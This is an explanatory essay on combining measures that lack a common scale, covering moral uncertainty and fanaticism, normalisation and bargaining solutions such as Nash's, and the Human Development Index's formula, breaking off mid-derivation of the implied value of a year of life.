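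The premise that people should maximise expected value across moral theories is more doubtful. Bentham's Bulldog defends it by treating moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts, so that a 50 per cent chance that animal suffering isn't bad should affect our choices as much as a 50 per cent chance that animals don't suffer. But someone who thinks it right to ignore tiny chances of enormous rewards can apply the same policy to moral theories. The argument shows that people who already accept maximising expected value across theories, and a constant rate between them, can't escape fanaticism by doubting the theories that imply it. It gives others little reason to accept either premise.

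### Equal influence as a safeguard

Lockhart called his rule, which gives every theory the same range in each decision, the Principle of Equity among Moral Theories. MacAskill and colleagues illustrate it with two theories that have equal credence:

| Option | First theory | Second theory | Sum | Second theory, rescaled | Sum after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
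| Second | 9 | 90 | 99 | 9 | 18 |
| Third | 0 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |

The third option narrowly wins if we add the raw numbers. After rescaling, the second option wins easily because it is nearly the best on both theories. If the theories have no common unit, the 100 in the table doesn't represent larger stakes than the 10, and the original sums are meaningless.

Lockhart compared his principle to a fair election, in which every qualified voter's ballot counts equally, however strongly the voter feels. Sepielli replied that we owe fairness to people, such as Kantians, and that we can't be unfair to a theory such as Kantianism, except perhaps by having too little credence in it. He also considered the choice of the range arbitrary, an objection that the theorems about variance are meant to answer.

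Sepielli is right about fairness, but preventing fanaticism is a reason to normalise that doesn't depend on fairness. Suppose we normalise theories to have the same variance, calculated with one fixed set of weights on all possible options. A theory with a credence of one in a million can then override a difference of one standard deviation on its rival only if the options differ by about a million standard deviations on the unlikely theory. At least one option must be half a million or more standard deviations from the unlikely theory's mean. By Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how common extreme values can be, such options have at most 4 trillionths of the total weight. The unlikely theory can still dominate, but only in decisions that involve these rare options.

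Whether normalisation prevents domination depends on the rule used. Equalising theories' ranges over all possible options lets Sophie's 1 per cent credence in absolutism stop her from saving her family, so normalisation can cause the kind of domination it was meant to prevent. Equalising their variances also fails if a theory's variance is infinite.

### Baker's objections to the proposed remedies

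MacAskill and colleagues' main response to fanaticism is that it also arises under uncertainty about facts, and that the best solution to the factual problem will probably work for moral uncertainty too. In the standard example, Pascal's mugging, a mugger promises an astronomical reward in return for a wallet, and even a tiny chance that the mugger is honest seems to justify handing it over. Baker examines the main solutions and finds each inadequate.

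A bound on value would prevent the mugging, but a person unsure about ethics can't assume that every plausible theory is bounded. On total utilitarianism, another happy life adds as much value as the one before, however many there are. A version in which value levels off would be a second theory, and the original would still dominate if the person had any credence in it. Baker adds that a person can reasonably value each additional happy day equally, so rationality doesn't clearly require bounded utility either.

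Baker takes more seriously the idea of leaving the theories unchanged and applying a saturating function to choice-worthiness. For example, someone might have a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, on which two options are worth 10 and 5, and 0.00001 in a fanatical theory, on which they are worth 5 and 1,000,000. The options' expected values are about 10 and 15, so the fanatical theory determines the choice. Replacing each value *x* with 100 × tanh(*x*/100), a curve that is nearly straight near zero and levels off at 100, changes the expected values to about 9.97 and 5, so the moderate theory determines the choice.

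However, the curve can hide differences that ought to count. Suppose we have credence 0.49 in theory A and 0.51 in theory B. One option is worth 100,000 on A and nothing on B, while the other is worth 10,000 on B and nothing on A. The first option's expected value is nearly ten times as high, but the curve puts both values so close to the ceiling that the second option wins by 51 to 49. A higher ceiling would reverse this result, but the same problem would recur at larger values.

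Baker also objects that people should be uncertain whether to use the curve at all. If the fanatical theory's prize is infinite, ignoring it is infinitely bad if people ought to maximise expected choice-worthiness, but only slightly good if they ought to use the curve. A small credence in the rule without a curve could then dominate the choice between the rules. This assumes that the two rules share a scale, and Baker acknowledges in a note that they may not. To avoid the regress, Baker suggests that people should follow the correct decision theory even when they don't know which one it is.

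Changing people's attitude to risk in another way does no better. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory can reduce the influence of small probabilities, but a large enough prize outweighs any reduction short of zero. Treating small probabilities as zero creates a different problem, because it makes a lottery with a tiny chance of doom and a near certainty of winning a penny equivalent to a free penny.

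Another approach lets people leave out possibilities they know to be false. Baker says we may know that the mugger is lying, but we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. The most awkward cases are amplifications, theories that agree with an ordinary theory about every choice but multiply its stakes by some number. No moral argument about cases can distinguish an amplification from the original theory. Amplifications also bring back the St Petersburg problem. If someone's credence halves each time the stakes double, every amplification adds the same amount to the expected difference between two options, so the sum grows without limit.

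Baker argues that normalisation avoids fanaticism by making people ignore differences in stakes, and uses Dudeism as an example. This criticism is too strong for some versions. A rule that fixes the scale over all decisions still allows one decision to have much higher stakes than another on the same theory. But it can't represent a theory on which nothing matters much, and Dudeism is presumably such a theory.

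### Three purposes of a normalisation

Some of this disagreement disappears once we ask what a normalisation is for. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues distinguish three possible purposes: describing how theories truly compare, setting a true comparison aside because following it would give some theories too much influence, and providing a scale where no true comparison exists.

Equal influence has little to support it as a description of the theories' stakes. If the near-absolutist theory and utilitarianism agree about the value of a life, then on the near-absolutist theory a lie is as bad as the loss of 10<sup>100</sup> lives, and a rule that gives a smaller figure is mistaken. Someone who finds this result absurd should question their credence in the near-absolutist theory, or the claim that the two theories agree about lives. MacAskill and colleagues themselves think that many theories share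 a universal scale, and on that view stakes are as real as any other part of a theory.

The second purpose is to limit the influence of larger stakes even when they are real. A familiar reason to do this with people is that most of us would think it unfair if a "utility monster", whose preferences are far stronger than anyone else's, could decide everything for everyone. Theories aren't owed fairness, so the reason to limit their influence must be that fanatical choices are unacceptable in themselves. A defender of the limit then has to explain why a person should knowingly choose what is worse in expectation, and why the limit should apply to Singer's view when its rival is Dudeism.

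If no true comparison exists, neither side can appeal to the size of the stakes, and giving the theories equal influence loses no information. Anyone who normalises still has to justify choosing one scale over others. The average and total views look like good candidates for normalisation, but Singer's view and Dudeism do not, because our confidence that famine matters more than bowling suggests that we can compare those two theories at least roughly.

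### Deciding without comparing theories

According to My Favourite Theory, which Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended in 2014, people should follow the theory in which they have the most credence. This needs no common unit, and a theory with little credence cannot dominate the decision. But it also ignores the stakes, so the person in Baker's first example would lie to avoid an awkward moment. It also depends on how we count theories. Someone with 60 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 40 per cent in Kant's ethics would follow utilitarianism, but would follow Kant's ethics if they divided utilitarianism into two versions with 30 per cent each. That would be strange if both versions recommended the same act.

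Szabo and colleagues propose rules that limit the influence of extreme values. They imagine a firefighting robot that can enter only one of two rooms before help arrives. A person has collapsed in the right-hand room, and there is a 50 per cent chance that four people are in the left-hand one. The robot's designers give it 0.99 credence in a form of utilitarianism and 0.01 in a form of deontology.

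| | Utilitarianism | Deontology | Expected choice-worthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-hand room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right-hand room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Maximising expected choice-worthiness sends the robot to the right because of a theory with 1 per cent credence. One of Szabo and colleagues' alternatives ranks options by their median value, weighted by credence, and sends it to the left. They prove that this rule isn't fanatical, but a theory with more than half the credence always determines the median, so the rule then gives the same answer as My Favourite Theory. Their other proposal averages the values after removing the most extreme ones. Neither proposal avoids the problem of comparison, since both assume that all the theories already share a scale.

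Jennifer Carr's *Normative Uncertainty without Theories* (2020) keeps the idea of expected choice-worthiness but, as Baker describes it, doesn't depend on comparing value between theories. Leaving theories out is appealing because few people have credences in complete moral theories. They are more likely to wonder whether a lie is bad enough to outweigh a friend's embarrassment, and they can answer by assigning probabilities to different exchange rates between the two. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that people usually think this way. They reply that a specific claim, such as that lying is wrong, can be true on many complete theories, so to know how much is at stake if it is true, we have to average over those theories, which requires comparing them. Someone with direct beliefs about the rates could deny needing this step, but would then have to say where those beliefs come from.

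### A trade between small and large universes

Comparing theories is even harder when we don't know how much there is to gain. Dai's *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* raises a puzzle about total utilitarianism and the value we lose if the universe's resources go unused. He starts from the moral parliament, an imaginary assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to our credence in it. Delegates who don't yet know how large the universe is could trade influence in small universes for influence in large ones.

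Suppose the universe is equally likely to contain one unit of resources or a million, and that total utilitarians and supporters of a rival theory would each control half in either case. Total utilitarians value resources in proportion to their amount. Their rivals value only the share they control, so half of the small universe is worth as much to them as half of the large one. The total utilitarians trade their half of the small universe for another tenth of the large one. Their expected resources rise from about 250,000 units to 300,000, and their rivals' expected share rises from 0.5 to 0.7. Both sides gain in expectation, but if the universe turns out to be small, the total utilitarians will have no influence in it.

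We seem to live in a universe with limited resources, and nobody made such a trade. Dai asks whether a total utilitarian should act as if they had, because they would have agreed to it beforehand. If so, total utilitarianism should have almost no say in what we do here, even though it seems that its larger stakes should make it dominate. A fixed normalisation chosen before anyone knew the size of the universe has much the same effect without any trade. Armstrong left this problem open in *Best utility normalisation method to date?*.

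Dai's later post, *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, accepts that a total utilitarian might reject the trade and look for value outside our universe instead. For example, if a much larger universe contains a simulation of ours, our descendants might find a way to influence that universe, and the stakes would again be enormous. Dai isn't sure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging. He recommends only that we become better at philosophy before anyone has to decide.

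## Can the choice of scale be avoided?

The units of the measures affect the ranking because a weighted sum adds them. Suppose the council instead multiplies each project's forest share by its number of people. A scores 0.9 × 1,000 = 900, C scores 720 and B scores 280. With people counted in thousands, the scores become 0.9, 0.72 and 0.28, and the order is the same. If new units multiply the forest measure by *a* and the people measure by *b*, project *x* beats project *y* when

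*af*(*x*) × *bn*(*x*) > *af*(*y*) × *bn*(*y*),

and *ab* cancels from both sides. The council can still weight the measures by raising each to a power, and the multipliers still cancel. If the powers add up to 1, this weighted product is a weighted geometric mean.

Welsch, in *Constructing Meaningful Sustainability Indices*, uses Dutch pollution figures to show the difference between the ordinary average and the geometric mean. Between 1980 and 1985, sulphur dioxide fell from 210 to 200 kilograms per hectare, while phosphorus rose from 306 to 310 kilotons. The ordinary average falls from 258 to 255. But a kiloton of phosphorus has about the same effect on soil and water as ten kilotons of nitrogen, so one could just as well express the phosphorus figures as 3,060 and 3,100 kilotons of nitrogen equivalent. The average then rises from 1,635 to 1,650. The geometric mean falls by 1.8 per cent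 with either unit.

### A theorem about units

Ebert and Welsch (2004), in *Meaningful environmental indices*, worked out which indices give a ranking that doesn't depend on the units. Their result for measures such as pollutant masses rests on these assumptions:

- Every measure is positive and has a true zero, and its unit can change separately from the others.
- The index ranks every combination of values, and no change of units alters the ranking.
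- Very small changes in the values never cause a jump in the ranking.
- An increase in any measure, with the others fixed, raises the index.

The index must then rank options in the same order as a weighted product. Suppose the council considers 0.8 of the forest and 1,000 people as good as 0.4 of the forest and 2,000 people. If new units halve the forest numbers and triple the people numbers, the pairs become 0.4 with 3,000 and 0.2 with 6,000. A ranking that does not depend on units must treat these as equally good too. Doubling the number of people therefore makes up for halving the forest from any starting point, as it does in a product.

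Other kinds of scale allow different indices:

| What can change | Example | Meaningful index |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit separately, but no zeros | masses of pollutants | weighted product |
| One shared unit, and each zero separately | utilities with a common unit | weighted sum |
| Each unit and each zero separately | temperatures on unrelated scales | one measure alone |
| A mixture of the first and third cases | pollutant masses and water temperature | one measure alone |

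Some water quality indices combine temperatures with masses, which Welsch says no index can do meaningfully.

The theorem assumes that the weights stay the same when the units change, so it doesn't oblige the council to multiply. If the council knows its exchange rate, it can adjust the weights to any new unit and keep using a sum. Welsch accepts sums of phosphorus and nitrogen because the ratio between their effects supplies the rate. A product is useful when nobody can state a rate, although using one still imposes a rate.

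### What does a product assume?

Like division by the maximum, a product depends on ratios, so it needs a true zero. Suppose 900 of the people in each project's figure already have water, and the council counts only the rest. The figures become 100 for A, 500 for B and 300 for C. C then has the highest product, at 180, against 100 for B and 90 for A.

It can be unclear where to put zero, even for a physical quantity. A project that keeps 99 per cent of the forest keeps about 1 per cent more than one that keeps 98 per cent, but it clears half as much. If the council multiplies the number of people supplied by the share of forest kept, the project that keeps 98 per cent needs to supply only about 1 per cent more people to win. If the council divides by the share cleared instead, that project needs to supply twice as many.

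A score of zero rules out a project. A project that cleared the whole forest and supplied a million people would lose to one that kept 1 per cent of the forest and supplied one person. Replacing zeros with a small number makes the result depend on that number. A project that cleared the whole forest and supplied 100,000 people would get 1,000 points and come first if its forest counted as 0.01, but would get 100 points and come last if it counted as 0.001.

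Range normalisation makes this worse because it gives a zero to the worst option on each measure. If the council normalises first and then multiplies, A and B both score 0, and C wins with 0.286. Adding the hopeless project E changes the scores to 0.667 for A and 0.476 for C, so A wins. Multiplying normalised scores therefore makes the result depend on the list of options again.

The powers are still weights, but they now apply to percentage changes. With equal powers, a 1 per cent rise in people makes up for roughly a 1 per cent loss of forest. A wins if the power on people is less than about 2.2 times the power on forest, C wins if it is between about 2.2 and 7.1 times, and B wins if it is higher. The council can make any of the three options win by changing the powers, just as it could by changing the units in a sum.

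With *w* for the powers, the implied exchange rate for small changes is

people per whole forest = (*w*<sub>f</sub> / *w*<sub>n</sub>) × (*n* / *f*).

With equal powers, the whole forest is worth about 1,111 people at A, 2,000 at C and 7,000 at B. Forest is worth more as it becomes scarcer, which many people would find sensible. Van Puyenbroeck and Rogge (2019), in *Geometric Mean Quantity Indices with Benefit-of-the-Doubt Weights*, mention this property and the penalty for uneven scores among the features of geometric averages, which the Human Development Index now uses. But these rates follow from the numbers of people and the forest shares in the projects, not from any choice by the council.

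Welsch calls the geometric mean relatively "prudent" because a sum lets a finite improvement in one pollutant cancel any deterioration in another. This is a good reason to prefer a product for things we want more of, but for pollutants a product is less prudent than a sum. If phosphorus fell to zero, the product would be zero however much sulphur dioxide remained. In a sum, the same fall could offset only a limited rise in sulphur dioxide.

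### The Nash bargaining solution

When two people negotiate, there is an obvious candidate for the zero, which is what happens if they fail to agree. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, set each side's utility at zero for that outcome and left each side's unit free. He looked for a solution that meets four conditions:

- No available agreement is better for both sides.
- If the situation is symmetrical, both sides gain equally.
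- Changing the unit or zero of either side's utility doesn't change the agreement.
- If some agreements become unavailable but the chosen one remains, the sides still choose it.

Only one rule satisfies all four. It picks the agreement with the largest product of gains,

(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>) × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>),

where *d*<sub>1</sub> and *d*<sub>2</sub> are the two utilities at the disagreement point.

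The proof uses units in which the agreement with the largest product gives each side a gain of 1. No available pair of gains adds up to more than 2, because some lottery between such a pair and (1, 1) would then have a product above the maximum of 1. All the available pairs therefore fit inside a symmetrical square with (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If everything in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). It remains the solution when we remove the unavailable pairs, by the last condition.

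In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter nine objects. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife in return. Bill gains 12 units of his utility and Jack gains 5 of his. This agreement maximises the product of their gains, at 60, and multiplying Jack's numbers by ten would leave it unchanged. If they maximised the sum of their utilities instead, the same change would give Jack everything except perhaps the pen, which both would value at 10.

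The forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* classifies Nash's solution as a collective normalisation, in which the scale for one utility function can depend on the others. If we divide Bill's gains by 12 and Jack's by 5, their normalised gains from the bargain add up to 2, and no other trade gives a higher sum. The bargain thus determines the scales, whereas range normalisation fixes them beforehand.

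The choice of disagreement point affects the result much as the choice of units affects a weighted sum. Suppose two people who value money in proportion to its amount can share 100 euros if they agree. They get 50 euros each if disagreement leaves both with nothing. If the first person would instead lose 60 euros without an agreement, the product (*x* + 60)(100 − *x*) is largest when the first person's share, *x*, is 20 euros. The person with more to lose gets less, so using this rule to define fairness would reward people who can threaten others.

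The council could treat forest and people as the two parties to a bargain, but the whole forest stays standing if no project goes ahead. Every project is worse than that for forest, so there would be no agreement. If the council instead measures each project's gains from the worst values among its three projects and multiplies them, C scores 0.4 × 200 = 80, while A and B score 0. Adding E to the list lowers the worst number of people to 200, and A then beats C by 560 to 400.

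### The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced Nash's last condition with the requirement that new opportunities must not harm a person if the other person's best possible result stays the same. Their solution gives both people the same fraction of their greatest possible gain, and makes that fraction as large as possible. It uses range normalisation, with the disagreement point at 0 and the best attainable value at 1, but equalises the scores instead of adding them.

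Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, compares these solutions in an imaginary negotiation. The European Union and a candidate country must agree on a tariff *t* between 0 and 1, which the country will charge on imports from the Union. Each gets 0 if they disagree.

| Union's utility | Country's utility | Nash tariff | Kalai-Smorodinsky tariff | Tariff with equal gains |
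|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − *t* | *t* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2(1 − *t*) | *t* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 1 − *t* | √*t* | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Doubling the Union's utilities affects only the rule that equalises gains, since that rule needs a common unit. The last row describes a country that is more averse to risk, and both bargaining solutions give it a lower tariff. If the Union can't check the country's attitude to risk, the country has a reason to hide its risk aversion, since claiming the utility *t* would raise the Nash tariff from 0.33 to 0.5.

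The best attainable value can affect the result even when nobody will get it. Suppose two villages share 90 units of water and value it in proportion to its amount, but the first can store only 45. Nash's solution gives each village 45 units. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives the first village 30 and the second 60, in proportion to the most each could get (45 and 90). If the first village had a tank that could hold all 90 units, its share would rise to 45, which its current tank can already hold.

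The rule also works less well with more than two people. Roth, in *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games*, considers agreements that can benefit the first and third people or the second and third, but never all three. If every benefit is worth 1, tossing a coin to choose between the two kinds of agreement gives expected gains of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution requires everyone to get the same fraction of their best attainable gain, which here is possible only if everyone gets nothing. Roth proves that with three or more people, no solution can be efficient, treat people symmetrically and guarantee that nobody loses when new agreements become possible without changing anyone's best attainable value.

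### Bargaining between moral theories

A solution that needs no common unit is attractive when the parties are moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use Nash's product with a person's credences as powers:

(gain on theory 1)<sup>credence in theory 1</sup> × (gain on theory 2)<sup>credence in theory 2</sup> × …

Dividing a theory with weight 0.6 into two identical versions with weight 0.3 each changes nothing, since *x*<sup>0.3</sup> × *x*<sup>0.3</sup> = *x*<sup>0.6</sup>. Under My Favourite Theory, such a division can change which option is chosen. Baker's amplifications, which multiply a theory's stakes without changing its advice, also have no effect here, because multiplying a theory's gains by a trillion multiplies every option's product by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged.

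If there are only two options and the disagreement point is the worst result for each theory, the solution is a lottery that follows each theory with a probability equal to the person's credence in it. Sophie, who has 1 per cent credence in absolutism, would tell the murderer the truth with 1 per cent probability. A third option can allow a compromise. If two theories assign three options the values (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), the middle option is the solution whenever the credence in each theory is above 0.3.

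The result can therefore depend on whether someone makes decisions separately or together. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Jenny, who must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reduce the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality.

| | Utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
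|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny considers both decisions together, she chooses the second row. If she considers them separately, she tosses a coin for each, which gives her an average of 0 on both theories. Someone who adds values at a constant rate doesn't face this problem when the two decisions are independent.

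Nash's product is also higher when a donation is divided between two charities, if each theory supports a different one. Many people like this result, but the product is no higher for the division than for a lottery that gives everything to one charity and has the same expected value on each theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their money would be just as happy with the lottery.

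The approach limits fanaticism without ruling it out. Suppose someone has 99 per cent credence in one theory and 1 per cent in another, and two options give these gains over the disagreement point:

| | Likely theory | Unlikely theory |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary option | 1,001 | 1 |
| Fanatical option | 1,000 | 2 |

Switching from the ordinary option to the fanatical one lowers the product by about 0.1 per cent through the likely theory but raises it by about 0.7 per cent through the unlikely one, so the fanatical option has the higher product. Disagreement would be so bad on the likely theory that the two options are nearly equal gains over it. If the gains on that theory were 11 for the ordinary option and 10 for the fanatical one, the ordinary option would have the higher product.

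Nobody knows what would happen if moral theories failed to agree, so someone has to choose the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider three candidates: doing nothing, picking a theory at random, and taking the worst result for each theory. If the worst results come from the full list of options, a hopeless option can change the decision. They suggest leaving out any option that is no better than another option on any theory and worse on at least one. They note that this also works for range and variance normalisation. If the council left out E and F when it calculated its ranges, neither project could change the winner. The regional dam still could, because it is the best project for people.

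In 2019 Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of expected choice-worthiness. In the published paper, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they consider it an open question whether bargaining is better than expected choice-worthiness with normalised theories.

Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, develop another approach, inspired by the idea that people should give each theory a share of their resources equal to their credence in it. They imagine someone torn between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong. If half the money pays for fertility treatment and half for contraception, the two cancel out. Representatives of the two theories would do better to agree to buy bed nets against malaria. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that their approach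 avoids comparing theories and removes the problem of fanaticism. But giving each theory a share of the money also determines how much influence it has, and makes the size of the person's budget the common scale.

### Rules that use only the order

Adding up ranks, as a Borda count does, discards the size of every difference. Welsch shows that it can also give contradictory results over time, with an example of three pollutants:

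| | First pollutant | Second pollutant | Third pollutant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Year 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Year 3 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

If an official compares two years at a time, pollution rises from year 1 to year 2 because two of the three pollutants increase. It rises again from year 2 to year 3, even though the first pollutant falls by three-quarters and the other two rise by only a quarter. But year 3 is cleaner than year 1 on two of the three pollutants, so pollution is lower in year 3 than in year 1 despite rising both times in between. If the official ranks all three years together, the years tie.

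Rankings alone are even less useful in bargaining. Kıbrıs reports a 1969 result by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley about two parties with infinitely many possible agreements. A solution that depends only on how each party ranks the agreements must either always favour the same party or always end in disagreement. Other rules are possible when the number of agreements is finite.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

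The council could put forest first and use the number of people only to break ties. Philosophers call this a lexical rule. It needs no exchange rate, but it nearly always ignores the number of people. A project that kept 90.1 per cent of the forest and supplied one person would beat A, which keeps 90 per cent and supplies 1,000.

Ignoring small differences in forest share would give the number of people supplied more influence, but it can make the choices circular. Suppose the council compares projects by people supplied when their forest shares differ by less than 0.5, and by forest share otherwise. C then beats A and B beats C, because the forest shares in each pair are close enough and the winner supplies more people. But A beats B, because A's forest share is 0.7 higher.

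A threshold avoids circular rankings. The council could require a minimum forest share and then choose the qualifying project that supplies the most people. B wins with a minimum of 0.2, C wins with 0.5, and A wins with 0.7 because no other project qualifies. The rule ignores how far a project is above or below the minimum. With a minimum of 0.5, a project that kept 0.499 of the forest and supplied 41,000 people would lose to C. Some developers of language models combine rewards in a similar way.

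### Leaving the weights open

When analysts don't know the right weights, they sometimes consider every set of weights that fits what they do know. For each option, they find the most it could fall short of the best one, called its maximum regret, and they choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. Wilson shows in *On the Variation of Max Regret* that this doesn't stop the result from depending on the units either. In his example, one version of a product scores 20 for reputation and earns 2 euros per unit sold, while another scores 44 and earns 1 euro. The analyst knows only that the manufacturer likes the first version at least as much as one that scores 24 and earns 1 euro.

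With profit in euros, the maximum regret is 4 for the first version and 1 for the second, so the second looks safer. With profit in cents, the maximum regrets are about 19 and 100, so the first looks safer. The analyst required the weights to add up to 1, and this rule allows different exchange rates between the measures when the unit changes. Like the OECD, Welsch suggests trying different normalisations, and he would report how many of the resulting indices show an improvement.

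### Where does the choice go?

Each of these rules makes at least one feature of the scale irrelevant, but the council still has to choose something else that can change the winner:

| Rule | What the council chooses | One choice | Another choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product with equal powers | The zero for people | Nobody: A wins | 900 people: C wins |
| Nash's product | The disagreement point | Worst of the three projects: C wins | Worst with E included: A wins |
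| Ranks | The list of projects | Original three: all tie | Dam included: the dam wins |
| Strict priority | The first measure | Forest: A wins | People: B wins |
| Threshold, then most people | The minimum forest share | 0.5: C wins | 0.7: A wins |

These choices may be easier than setting an exchange rate. For example, a council might know that the valley needs half its forest to prevent floods, but not how many people's water supply a hectare of forest is worth.

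But any rule for choosing between A and C implies a judgement about the trade-off. Choosing A treats 30 percentage points of forest as worth at least as much as supplying another 200 people, and choosing C treats them as worth no more. The council can avoid such a judgement only when one project is at least as good as the other on both measures, as A, B and C all are compared with E.

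## How does the Human Development Index combine income with life expectancy?

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) makes this kind of trade-off for nearly every country in its Human Development Index, which combines average income, which has no upper limit, with life expectancy and years of schooling, which vary much less. Even tiny changes in the index make news. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) warns that the world's score rose by only 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. In *India Enters the High Human Development Group at 0.700* (2026), the politician Kamlesh Bhagatkar welcomes India's rise to 0.700, the threshold for UNDP's "high human development" group.

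### From four indicators to one score

UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) give each indicator a fixed minimum and maximum. UNDP calls the minimums "natural zeros" and the maximums "aspirational targets".

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum | UNDP's reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years | No country fell below 20 in the 20th century, and 85 is a realistic target for many |
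| Expected schooling of a child starting now | 0 years | 18 years | 18 years is enough for a master's degree in most countries |
| Average schooling of adults | 0 years | 15 years | 15 was the highest national average projected for 2025 |
| Income per head | $100 | $75,000 | Very poor economies have a lot of unrecorded production, and income above $75,000 should not raise the score |

Life expectancy and the two schooling indicators go through ordinary range normalisation with these end points. The education score is the average of the two schooling scores. For income, UNDP first takes logarithms:

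income score = (ln income − ln 100) / (ln 75,000 − ln 100).

The base of the logarithm makes no difference because it cancels. The index is the geometric mean of the three scores,

(health × education × income)<sup>1/3</sup>.

The technical notes show the calculation for Benin, using 2023 data. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* gives the figures for Kuwait, a much richer country.

| | Kuwait | Benin |
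|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy | 80.4 | 60.8 |
| Health score | 60.4 / 65 = 0.929 | 40.8 / 65 = 0.628 |
| Expected and average schooling | 15.9 and 7.6 | 10.4 and 3.2 |
| Education score | (0.883 + 0.507) / 2 = 0.695 | (0.578 + 0.213) / 2 = 0.396 |
| Income per head | $56,612 | $3,806 |
| Income score | 0.958 | 0.550 |
| Index | 0.852 | 0.515 |

### Why take the logarithm of income, and why cap it?

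UNDP treats income as a stand-in for people's capabilities, meaning what they are able to do and be. It argues that each extra dollar expands these capabilities by less than the one before, so the index uses the logarithm of income. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 per person raises the income score by 0.105, and so does going from $20,000 to $40,000.

The logarithm also keeps income from swamping health and education in comparisons between countries. With it, Kuwait's income score is 1.7 times Benin's, close to the ratios of 1.8 for education and 1.5 for health. If UNDP scaled raw income between the same end points, Kuwait would score 0.754 and Benin 0.049, making Kuwait's income score 15 times as high.

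The rankings of countries with similar scores would change too. The next table shows the index recalculated for five countries, first with raw income and then with an ordinary average of the three scores instead of the geometric mean.

| Country | Life expectancy | Average schooling | Income per head | Index | With raw income | With an ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Türkiye | 77.2 | 9.0 | $34,507 | 0.853 | 0.686 | 0.854 |
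| Kuwait | 80.4 | 7.6 | $56,612 | 0.852 | 0.787 | 0.861 |
| Georgia | 74.5 | 12.7 | $20,753 | 0.844 | 0.590 | 0.845 |
| Brunei | 75.3 | 9.3 | $75,827 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.847 |
| Benin | 60.8 | 3.2 | $3,806 | 0.515 | 0.231 | 0.524 |

Türkiye is just ahead of Kuwait in the published index, but it would be a tenth of a point behind if the index used raw income. Georgia ranks above Brunei, although its people earn little more than a quarter as much. With raw income, Brunei would rank first of the five countries and Georgia would fall far behind it.

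The logarithm slows the growth of the income score without stopping it, so UNDP adds a cap. Without the cap, a country that went from $75,000 to $150,000 a head would see its income score rise from 1 to 1.105 and its index rise by 3.4 per cent. With the cap, the score and the index stay the same. Nine countries were above $75,000 in 2023, including Norway, Qatar and Singapore. Diminishing returns alone can't justify the cap, since they imply that extra income adds little, not nothing. UNDP has decided that income above $75,000 a head should not count as human development.

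### The change to a geometric mean in 2010

Until 2010 the index was an ordinary average of the three scores, with the constant trade-offs that economists call perfect substitutability. Sagar and Najam (1998) noted that UNDP had not significantly changed its method since 1991. The main purpose of the 2010 revision was to drop perfect substitutability, according to *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012).

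UNDP changed some indicators and end points in the same year that it switched to the geometric mean, so comparing the rankings published before and after doesn't isolate the effect of the new mean. The last column of the table above shows that effect for today's data. An ordinary average would put Kuwait ahead of Türkiye and Brunei ahead of Georgia, reversing the published order. Kuwait and Brunei both combine very high incomes with much weaker schooling, and the geometric mean penalises this unevenness.

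*What the new HDI tells us about Africa* rejects critics' charge that the revised index is biased against Africa. The new mean lowers Benin's score by about 0.009 and Kuwait's by almost the same amount, although Benin's loss is larger as a share of its score.

The revision also changed which end points affect the ranking. Raising the maximum for life expectancy or income now scales the scores of all countries below the maximum by the same factor, so no two of them can swap places. It can still move a country across a fixed threshold. If UNDP raised the income maximum to $80,000, India's score would fall from 0.700 to 0.698, returning it to the medium group.

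The minimums affect rankings. UNDP's minimum life expectancy is 20, and any minimum above about 25 would put Kuwait ahead of Türkiye, because Kuwaitis live 3.2 years longer and raising the minimum makes that difference proportionally larger. A minimum of 20 also implies that a country where people live to 80 has done one and a half times as well on health as one where they live to 60. The historical record is a sensible basis for choosing 20, but it can't establish that ratio.

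### What is a year of life worth?

The index gives no explicit price for a year of life, but its formula implies one. Write *L* for life expectancy and *y* for income per head. A small gain in life expectancy raises the health score by a proportion of 1/(*L* − 20) per year gained. A small gain in income raises the income score by a proportion of 1/[*y* ln(*y*/100)] per dollar. With equal powers these proportions must balance, so the implied exchange rate is

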